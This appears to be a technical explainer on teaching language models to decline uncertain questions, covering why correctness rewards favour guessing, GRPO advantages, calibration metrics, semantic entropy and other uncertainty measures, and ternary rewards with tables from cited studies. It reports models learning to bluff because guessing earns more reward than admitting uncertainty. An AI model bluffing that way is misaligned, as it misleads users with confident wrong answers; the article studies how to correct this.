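# Using Uncertainty Estimates in Reinforcement Learning Rewards to Teach Language Models When to Decline

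## Background: why models guess, and what calibrated refusal means

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then adjust it in further stages (post-training), one of which is reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics, programming and factual questions, but it has also tended to make them answer when "I don't know" would have served the user better.

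Several research groups try to stop models from guessing by changing the reward. They measure how uncertain the model is, for example by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. They build that measurement into the reward, so that the model gets a higher reward for declining than for answering when it is likely to be wrong.

### Why guessing pays

The usual reward in this kind of training, the correctness reward, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model gets a question right 20% of the time, its average reward for answering is 0.2, while its reward for writing "I don't know" is always 0. Answering would still have the higher average reward if the model were right only 2% of the time.

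This form of the argument comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank answer, where a student can only gain by bluffing. Their proof assumes a grader that gives 1 to at least one possible answer and 0 to every form of "I don't know". Whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is right, at least one answer has a probability above zero of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than declining.

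Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. This can have a large effect on rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-thinking-mini, according to figures in *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web account of the research. o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75%, and declined 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined 52%.

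In a follow-up experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard in which the model answered each SimpleQA question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from roughly 44% of questions to 14%. Accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

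The same logic applies to training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that the correctness reward scores a lucky guess the same as knowledge and an abstention the same as an error. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used this reward to train two models that sometimes declined when a prompt invited them to. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had declined 32.5% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 6.0%. After training on that set, neither declined at all. Accuracy rose from 23.0% to 37.0% for Qwen and from 38.7% to 56.3% for Llama. But Qwen's wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%, while those of Llama, which had rarely declined before training, fell from 55.3% to 43.7%.

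Pretraining leaves a language model prone to plausible falsehoods even before reinforcement learning, because some facts follow no pattern. Birthdays are the standard example. Each person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and nothing else in the text helps the model choose between them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reward in reinforcement learning then helps determine whether the model states such guesses or withholds them.

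### What counts as declining

"Refusal" usually means that a model turns down a harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon. In calibrated refusal, the model declines because it is likely to be wrong, even if the request is harmless. The usual technical term for this is abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses that term for both kinds of refusal, but its framework separates three checks: whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident in its response, and whether the request and response fit human values. The rewards discussed here concern the model's confidence. A model can do well on that check and still help someone make a weapon, or it can refuse every dangerous request and still make up facts.

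It also matters whether the model doesn't know the answer or the question has none. A model with better sources should give a real person's unlisted birthday, but no model should give a birthday for someone who never lived. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models abstain when they should, treats a reply as an abstention if it says "I don't know" or points out what is wrong with the question. Its main finding is that models trained to reason at length fail on unanswerable questions.

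Part of the problem may be that a model recognises an unanswerable question but lacks the confidence to decline, as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests. The researchers could train a simple classifier on reasoning models' internal activity to estimate whether a question was unanswerable. They also measured how much confidence the models gave to writing "I don't know" at the point where they stopped reasoning. That confidence was lower when a model then invented an answer than when it correctly abstained.

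### How training on sampled answers works

Most methods in this field use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. Algorithms of this kind need to estimate whether an answer did better or worse than expected. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each answer with other answers the model gave to the same question.

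For each question the model first produces a group of answers, the rollout group; the DeepSeekMath team used 64. The reward function scores every one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The outcome is the answer's advantage:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

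Finally, the update raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move any token's probability. The original version of the algorithm also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, but Damani and colleagues leave that penalty out.

For the 20% question, a group of ten answers might contain two right, seven wrong and one "I don't know". The rewards are then two 1s and eight 0s, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. These steps give each right answer an advantage of +2, and each wrong answer and the "I don't know" an advantage of −0.5. The advantages of the nine attempts add up to +0.5, while the abstention gets −0.5, so the model becomes slightly more likely to attempt the question.

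If all nine attempts had been wrong, which happens about 13% of the time at these odds, every reward and every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. The same happens with any question the model never gets right. Such groups therefore don't discourage declining. But Gao and colleagues found that abstention vanished altogether, so the habit of answering presumably spread from questions the model sometimes guesses correctly to questions it never gets right.

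The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. In a group of ten with five right answers, each right answer gets an advantage of +1, while a single right answer in ten gets +3. Removing the division has a drawback too, because a rare success on a hard question may be just what the model should learn from.

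A worse side effect appears when the model has to state a probability. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that, for events whose outcome is partly chance, the division pushes models towards overconfident predictions, and that the update is approximately unbiased without it. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, the model's forecasts vary between 78% and 82%, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. When the event happens, the 82% forecast earns 0.05 more than the 78% forecast. When it doesn't, the 78% forecast earns 0.20 more. The event happens four times as often as it doesn't, so the small upward pushes balance the large downward ones and the forecasts stay near 80%. Dividing each group's rewards by their spread makes all the pushes the same size, so the more frequent upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the forecasts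 drift upwards.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes a system for training forecasting models, subtracts the mean but drops the division for this reason. It adds that, depending on the reward and the spread of the forecasts, the division can flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes instead of causing overconfidence. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) also drops the division. So two papers that both report using GRPO may have trained with updates that affect confidence differently.

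### Two senses of reward shaping

Adding terms to a reward is called reward shaping, and it is the subject of an old theorem. In the strict sense, shaping helps an agent learn without changing which behavior is optimal, but carelessly added terms can change the optimal behavior. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an agent that learned to drive in circles because it was rewarded for progress towards its goal but not penalized for moving away.

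Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount the task applies to later rewards. Going round in a circle then brings no net gain, and the policy that was best before is still best. They also proved the converse: any other kind of addition may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the task. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for a common family of learning algorithms such a term has the same effect as different starting estimates of what each action is worth. It changes where learning starts and leaves its destination alone.

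This kind of reward shaping cannot teach a model to decline, because it adds the same total to the reward for every answer to a given question, whether the answer is right, wrong or "I don't know". This holds when each token counts as an action, rewards are not discounted, and the potential is zero once the answer is complete, because the intermediate terms then cancel. GRPO removes the remaining total when it subtracts the group mean.

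Most people who write about language models, including Pavlenko and colleagues, use the phrase loosely to mean any reward that combines several aims into one number. The added terms in such a reward are meant to change the best policy. For example, if "I don't know" earned 0.3, declining would earn more on average than answering the 20% question. But the theorem no longer applies, so nothing guarantees that a model rewarded for declining will decline on the right questions.

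### Measuring whether confidence is any use

To decline the right questions, a model needs a number that tracks its chance of being right. This may be a probability it writes beside its answer or something computed from its outputs. The number is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be correct. Kalai and colleagues take the idea from the statistician Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on 30% of the days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

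Pretrained models are often well calibrated by this standard, but reinforcement learning can make them less so. OpenAI's plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

The following table contains ten invented answers, five right and five wrong, with two different sets of confidence numbers attached to them.

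| Number of answers | Outcome | Varied confidence | Flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | right | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | wrong | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | right | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | wrong | 10% | 50% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. In the varied column, answers given 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, and those given 10% are right 20%. Both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. In the flat column, confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so the ECE is a perfect 0. The result depends on the bins, as Pavlenko and colleagues warn. With a single bin, the varied column would also score 0, because its overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel.

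The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It needs no bins, and lower is better. The varied column scores 0.17 and the flat column 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance level is 0.5. This example has 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In the varied column, the right answer has the higher number in 16 pairs, the same number in 8 and the lower number in 1, so the AUROC is 0.80. In the flat column, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50.

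Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose it declines whenever its confidence is below 50%. With the varied numbers, it answers five of the ten questions, a coverage of 50%, and gets four of the five right. With the flat numbers, it answers all ten and gets five right. If the threshold is 51% instead, it answers none. Although the flat numbers have the better ECE, they don't distinguish good answers from bad ones, so no threshold would make the model answer only some of the questions.

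Accuracy is hard to interpret without coverage, the share of questions a model answers. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Qwen's accuracy on NaturalQuestions rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, mostly because its coverage rose from 67.5% to 100%. Among the questions it answered, the share it got right rose only from about 34% to 37%.

Results close to the flat column occur in practice. Damani and colleagues used the correctness reward to train a model on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then fitted a simple probe to the model's internal activity to predict whether each answer was right. The model was right 63% of the time. The probe's ECE was 0.10, much lower than the 0.37 for the model's stated confidence, but its AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 it would have scored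 by assigning 63% confidence to every answer.

They also tried the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. This measure had the opposite fault, with an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72. It is the better starting point for deciding when to decline, because a developer with some graded examples can rescale numbers that are consistently too high without changing their order, at least for questions like those examples. Such rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original numbers didn't.

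## What entropy, variance and agreement measure

To reward a model for declining when it is likely to be wrong, developers need to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. They can compute this estimate from the model's token probabilities, from several answers to the same question, or from several versions of the model. To illustrate all three, suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, giving "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once. Canberra is right, but most of the measures don't depend on which answer is correct.

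### Token entropy and sequence probability

Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. If p(v) is the probability of token v at step t, the entropy at that step is

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose three city names are each a single token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the first token of its answer. The entropy at that step is 0.90 nats.

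Researchers often average token entropy over the whole answer, which makes the result depend on phrasing. If the model always begins with "The capital of Australia is", it has almost no uncertainty about those five words. Averaging the city's entropy of 0.90 nats over all six tokens gives about 0.15, although the model is no surer of the city than if it had answered with the city alone.

Sequence probability is the chance that the model produces one particular answer s to question x. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the tokens before it:

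p(s | x) = Πᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x)

The negative logarithm of an answer's probability serves as an uncertainty score. Long answers get low probabilities even if the model is confident in every token. For example, twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%. Many methods therefore divide the logarithm by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) because it worked in their early experiments, but they say it has little theoretical justification.

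Sequence probability and token entropy both depend on how the answer is worded, as well as on what the answer is. A model might write "Canberra is Australia's capital" half the time and "Australia's capital is Canberra" the other half. Each sentence then has a probability of only 0.5, and the entropy at the first word is 0.69 nats, even though the model names the same city every time.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

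Agreement avoids this problem by comparing the meanings of whole answers. For M samples, the agreement of answer yᵢ is

a(yᵢ) = (number of samples with the same meaning as yᵢ) / M

This gives 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne. Some versions don't count the answer itself. Each "Canberra" then matches five of the other nine samples, so its agreement would be 0.56.

Agreement is easy to confuse with accuracy. The "confidence score" in *UALIGN* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024), a method for training models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge, measures accuracy as the share of samples that match the reference answer. In this example the score is also 0.6, because the most common answer is right. If the model had said "Sydney" six times and "Canberra" three times, the highest agreement would still be 0.6, but the confidence score would be 0.3.

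Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, summarises the whole set of samples in one number. It groups answers into clusters that share a meaning and takes the entropy of the clusters:

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the model gives any answer with meaning c. One way to estimate it is to add up the sequence probabilities of the sampled answers in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to 1. A simpler way is to use the share of samples in each cluster, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that this performs about as well. For the ten samples it gives

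SE = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Kuhn and colleagues formed the clusters using a smaller language model trained to detect whether one text follows from another. Two answers share a cluster if each follows from the other. The smaller model processes the question along with each answer, since "Canberra" alone isn't a complete statement. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

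Clustering can change the entropy considerably. If four of the six Canberra samples read "Canberra" and two read "It's Canberra", counting exact strings gives an entropy of 1.28 nats, while semantic entropy stays at 0.90. R-Tuning-U, an earlier method for teaching models to abstain, counts exact strings. To avoid treating paraphrases as different answers, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) uses clusters instead. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues on 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without clustering.

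Semantic entropy is measured per question, so every sample in a rollout group has the same value, and adding it to each reward would change nothing once GRPO subtracted the group's mean. Agreement is measured for each answer, but it ignores how the remaining answers are spread. For example, if six of ten answers are "Canberra", its agreement is 0.6 whether the other four are all "Sydney" or four different wrong cities, but the entropy is 0.67 nats in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

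### Similarity in place of clusters

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or different. This caused an error when Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The clustering put these in separate groups, which raised the entropy and wrongly indicated that the model was making up its answer.

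Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with degrees of similarity. Their method fills a table, the kernel matrix K, with the similarity of every pair of answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. It then divides the table by the number of samples and computes its eigenvalues λᵢ. These add up to 1 and show how many distinct meanings the answers contain and how much weight each has. The von Neumann entropy is the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues:

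H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

If different cities have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues in the Canberra example are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is again 0.90 nats. If the similarity is 0.8, the eigenvalues become about 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03, and the entropy falls to 0.40 nats.

Such a fall would be an improvement for the BSkyB dates but a mistake for the cities, because only one of the cities can be the capital. The risk is greatest when the similarities come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that related texts get similar lists. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) point out in *SAGE* that embeddings can be nearly the same for different answers, such as 52, 53 and 54, the options A to D, or the expressions x + 1 and x + 2.

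Their remedy, designed because plain entropies made weak training targets, multiplies the similarity of two texts by a factor that depends on their final answers:

K = (text similarity)^α × (c + (1 − c)m)^β

Here m is 1 if the final answers match and 0 if they don't. The weights α and β set how much each part counts, and c lies between 0 and 1. When c is 0, conflicting answers count as completely dissimilar however alike they look, and when c is 1, whether the final answers match has no effect. The method also divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, so the result runs from 0 to 1.

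### Variance, and what is varying

"Predictive variance" can refer to several quantities, depending on what varies.

It may be the samples from one model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, define cosine dispersion, the average distance between the embeddings of G sampled answers:

CD = (1/G²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − cos(yᵢ, yⱼ))

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If no cosine is negative, the dispersion equals the variance of the embeddings around their mean, after each embedding is scaled to length 1. In the Canberra example, 54 of the 100 ordered pairs name different cities. If each of those pairs has a cosine of 0.8, the dispersion is 0.54 × 0.2, or about 0.11.

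It may instead be the model that varies. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass, and an ensemble consists of several separately trained models. If version m gives Canberra a probability of pₘ, and p̄ is the average over M versions, the variance is

Var = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)²

Suppose ten versions of a model each give the answer "Canberra" a probability of 0.6. The variance across versions is 0, although each version is unsure. If six versions give it 1 and four give it 0, the average is still 0.6, but the variance is 0.24. Ten samples from one model cannot reveal this difference. Kuhn and colleagues expected an ensemble to improve their method but judged it too expensive to train several large models.

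Computing the variance of correctness requires knowing the right answer. If each right sample scores 1, each wrong sample scores 0, and p is the share that are right, the variance is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and is 0.09 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. A model rewarded for declining at high variance would therefore decline questions it gets right half the time and answer those it gets right one time in ten. The following table compares the measures for different sets of ten answers.

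| Ten samples | Highest agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) | Share right | Variance of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Canberra 9, Sydney 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Canberra 6, Sydney 3, Melbourne 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Sydney 9, Canberra 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Sydney 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement and semantic entropy have the same problem, since ten answers of "Sydney" score the same as ten of "Canberra". These measures are useful only if a model's answers are more consistent when they are right.

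### From disagreement to ignorance

Declining whenever the samples disagree assumes that disagreement shows the model doesn't know the answer. That inference has three premises:

1. The question has only one right answer.
2. Answers that the measure counts as different really conflict.
3. The answers differ because the model lacks knowledge, rather than because the question is unclear.

Answering whenever the samples agree requires a further premise, that a model without the knowledge gives varied wrong answers instead of repeating one.

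If a question has one right answer and the samples are clustered correctly, at most one cluster can be right, so the share of right samples can't exceed the share in the largest cluster. In the Canberra example, no more than 60% of the samples could be right, whatever Australia's capital was. All ten could also be wrong, as they would be if the capital were Perth. Disagreement on such questions is therefore firm evidence that some samples are wrong, but how strongly agreement indicates a right answer depends on how models behave.

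Kuhn and colleagues checked their clustering against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it was right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two-way entailment scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on several measures of match with human clusters, where 1 is perfect. Some errors occur because the rule requires each answer to imply the other. "Canberra, founded in 1913" implies "Canberra", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two can end up in separate clusters and raise the entropy.

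Embeddings make the opposite error with numbers. Suppose ten samples give 52 four times, 53 three times and 54 three times. At most 40% are right, and the entropy over final answers is high, at 1.09 nats. But if the embeddings of the three numbers have a cosine of 0.95, the cosine dispersion is only 0.03. For arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, matching the final answers exactly is simpler and safer.

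Entropy can be high when a question has several right answers. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and always gives one of four right answers, each equally likely, its entropy is log 4, or 1.39 nats. This is higher than in the Canberra example, although every sample is right. In general, N equally likely right answers give an entropy of log N.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of related questions. Each set had one question with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that the model couldn't answer without asking what the user meant. The experiment discarded answers in order of uncertainty and tracked the quality of the rest. In the table below, a measure scores 0 if it did no better than discarding answers at random and 1 if it discarded them in the ideal order.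 Scores are averages over five models.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Agreement with the other samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

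All 16 measures in the study did worse on average when questions had several right answers, although some improved slightly on two of the models. Stated confidence declined the most on average, but it held up well for GPT-4.1. A smaller test on two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, also found a decline.

**Shared misconceptions.** Many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model trained on their writing might say so ten times out of ten. Its agreement would be 1 and its entropy 0. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found this pattern in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which produced the same text ten times for about 12% of its false answers on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

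*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors in several models, defined as wrong answers whose meaning was repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for other errors but 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because the entropy is 0 when every sample agrees. No right answer can score lower, so semantic entropy can at best tie the two. But the AUROC of the model's own token probabilities also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

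In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made fewer other errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If that holds for newer models, agreement will miss a growing share of errors. A second model can help, because different models rarely share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity as it read the first model's answer. Adding this to a similar classifier for the first model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test.

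### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Researchers distinguish uncertainty from missing knowledge (epistemic), which more information could remove, from uncertainty in the question or the world (aleatoric). The standard way to separate them compares several predictions:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement between predictions

If each of the ten versions of the model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average prediction has 0.90 nats of entropy, all of it from uncertainty within individual predictions. If six versions are certain of Canberra, three of Sydney and one of Melbourne, the average prediction is the same, but all of its entropy comes from disagreement between versions. The usual interpretation attributes disagreement between versions to missing knowledge, and entropy within individual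 predictions to the question or the world.

On that reading, the semantic entropy of a single model is entirely aleatoric, as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out. Yet Farquhar and colleagues use it to detect errors caused by a lack of knowledge. Both can be right, since a model may spread its probability over several answers because it lacks a fact. Asked for an obscure person's birthday, ten separately trained models might all spread their probability over many dates. The models would hardly disagree with one another, even though a birth certificate would settle the question.

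*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) varies the question instead of the model. The method generates several clarified versions and has the model answer each one. Disagreement between the answers to different clarifications indicates an unclear question, and entropy among the answers to a single clarification indicates missing knowledge, so the two terms of the formula swap meanings. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea with von Neumann entropy in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. Their example is "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could mean a team or a player. This approach requires more sampling, since five clarifications with ten answers each make fifty answers to one question.

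Token entropy, agreement, semantic entropy and cosine dispersion can't make this separation when they are computed from one model's answers to one wording of a question. They may not even show uncertainty when a question is unclear. The samples disagree if the model switches between teams and players, but they agree if it always assumes a team. In *Why Don't You Know?*, models almost never asked for clarification, and their uncertainty was lower on unclear questions than on questions they got wrong.

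The distinction matters for a reward because the model should respond differently in each case. A model that lacks knowledge should decline, one facing an unclear question should ask what the user means, and one that knows several right answers should give one of them. A reward based on disagreement alone would teach the model to decline even when it knows several right answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a separate signal of ambiguity helps predict errors, but its method requires training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

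### Turning an entropy into a probability

Semantic entropy estimated by counting can reach log 10, or 2.30 nats, with ten samples and 4.16 nats with 64, so an entropy of 0.90 nats does not mean a 90% chance of error. Dividing by the maximum puts the entropy between 0 and 1, but the 0.39 this gives for the Canberra example doesn't mean a 39% chance of error either.

Entropy also depends on the temperature, a sampling setting. Lowering it makes likely tokens even more likely. For example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and reduces the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Xue and colleagues sampled at 0.2 with a different example in each prompt, so an entropy threshold from one study would not suit the other.

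Platt scaling converts such a score into a probability by using answers that people or another model have already marked right or wrong. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) use it in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. For a score s, the estimated probability of error is

p = σ(As + B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the values of A and B that make the marks on the labelled answers most probable. Jenane and colleagues compute the entropy from answers sampled at a temperature of 1, but they mark a separate answer sampled at 0.1, which approximates the model's best attempt. The result estimates how often that best attempt is wrong at a given entropy, so it is the same for a sampled "Canberra" as for a sampled "Sydney".

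Suppose the fit gives A = 2 and B = −2. An entropy of 0 then becomes a 12% chance of error, 0.90 nats becomes 45%, and 2.30 nats becomes 93%. A developer can compare these numbers with the reward for declining, at least for questions like the labelled ones. But because A is positive, the scores stay in the same order. Equal entropies also still get equal estimates, so ten answers of "Sydney" and ten of "Canberra", which both have an entropy of 0, both get an error estimate of 12%.

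## What a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" should earn

The most direct way to make declining worthwhile is to reward it. A ternary reward has separate values for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". These values determine how likely a model must be to be right before answering has a higher expected reward than declining. The reward includes no measure of uncertainty, so the model has to learn from experience on which questions its chance of being right is too low.

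### The answering threshold

Suppose a model would get a question right with probability p. Its average reward for answering is

p × r_right + (1 − p) × r_wrong

and its reward for declining is always r_abstain. Answering therefore earns more when

p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_right − r_wrong)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. Under the correctness reward it is 0, so any chance of being right justifies a guess. If "I don't know" earned 0.3 and the other values stayed the same, the threshold would be 0.3.

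In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose a version called Reinforced Hesitation, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. The threshold is then λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1, 75% for λ = 3 and about 99% for λ = 100. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis. λ is also the number of right answers worth giving up to avoid one wrong answer.

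Different sets of rewards can give the same threshold. Rewards of 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer give a threshold of t. Rewards of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) also give a threshold of t, because adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which choice has the higher expected reward.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to reject whenever the probability of being right falls below a level that depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. This is the best decision when that probability is known, but a model trained with matching rewards may not learn to make it.

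### What ternary rewards achieve on familiar questions

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models using GRPO with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%. For comparison, it also used a binary reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided.

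| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the binary reward, the ternary reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and the rate of wrong answers by 20.1 points. The model mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong, since its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 60% to 74%. Wei and colleagues also found that, during training, abstention became more common in rollout groups where every attempt was wrong and less common in groups that contained a right answer.

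Mohamadi and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, each with a different penalty. "Wrong" in this table includes replies in an unusable format.

| λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
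| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 loses only 0.9 right answers per hundred questions and avoids 5.2 wrong ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 loses 19.0 right answers and avoids only 2.5 wrong ones, or about 7.6 right answers lost for each error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does five times as much. Training with a given λ does not always produce the best score at that λ. When scored at λ = 2, the model trained with λ = 1 does slightly better than the one trained with λ = 2.

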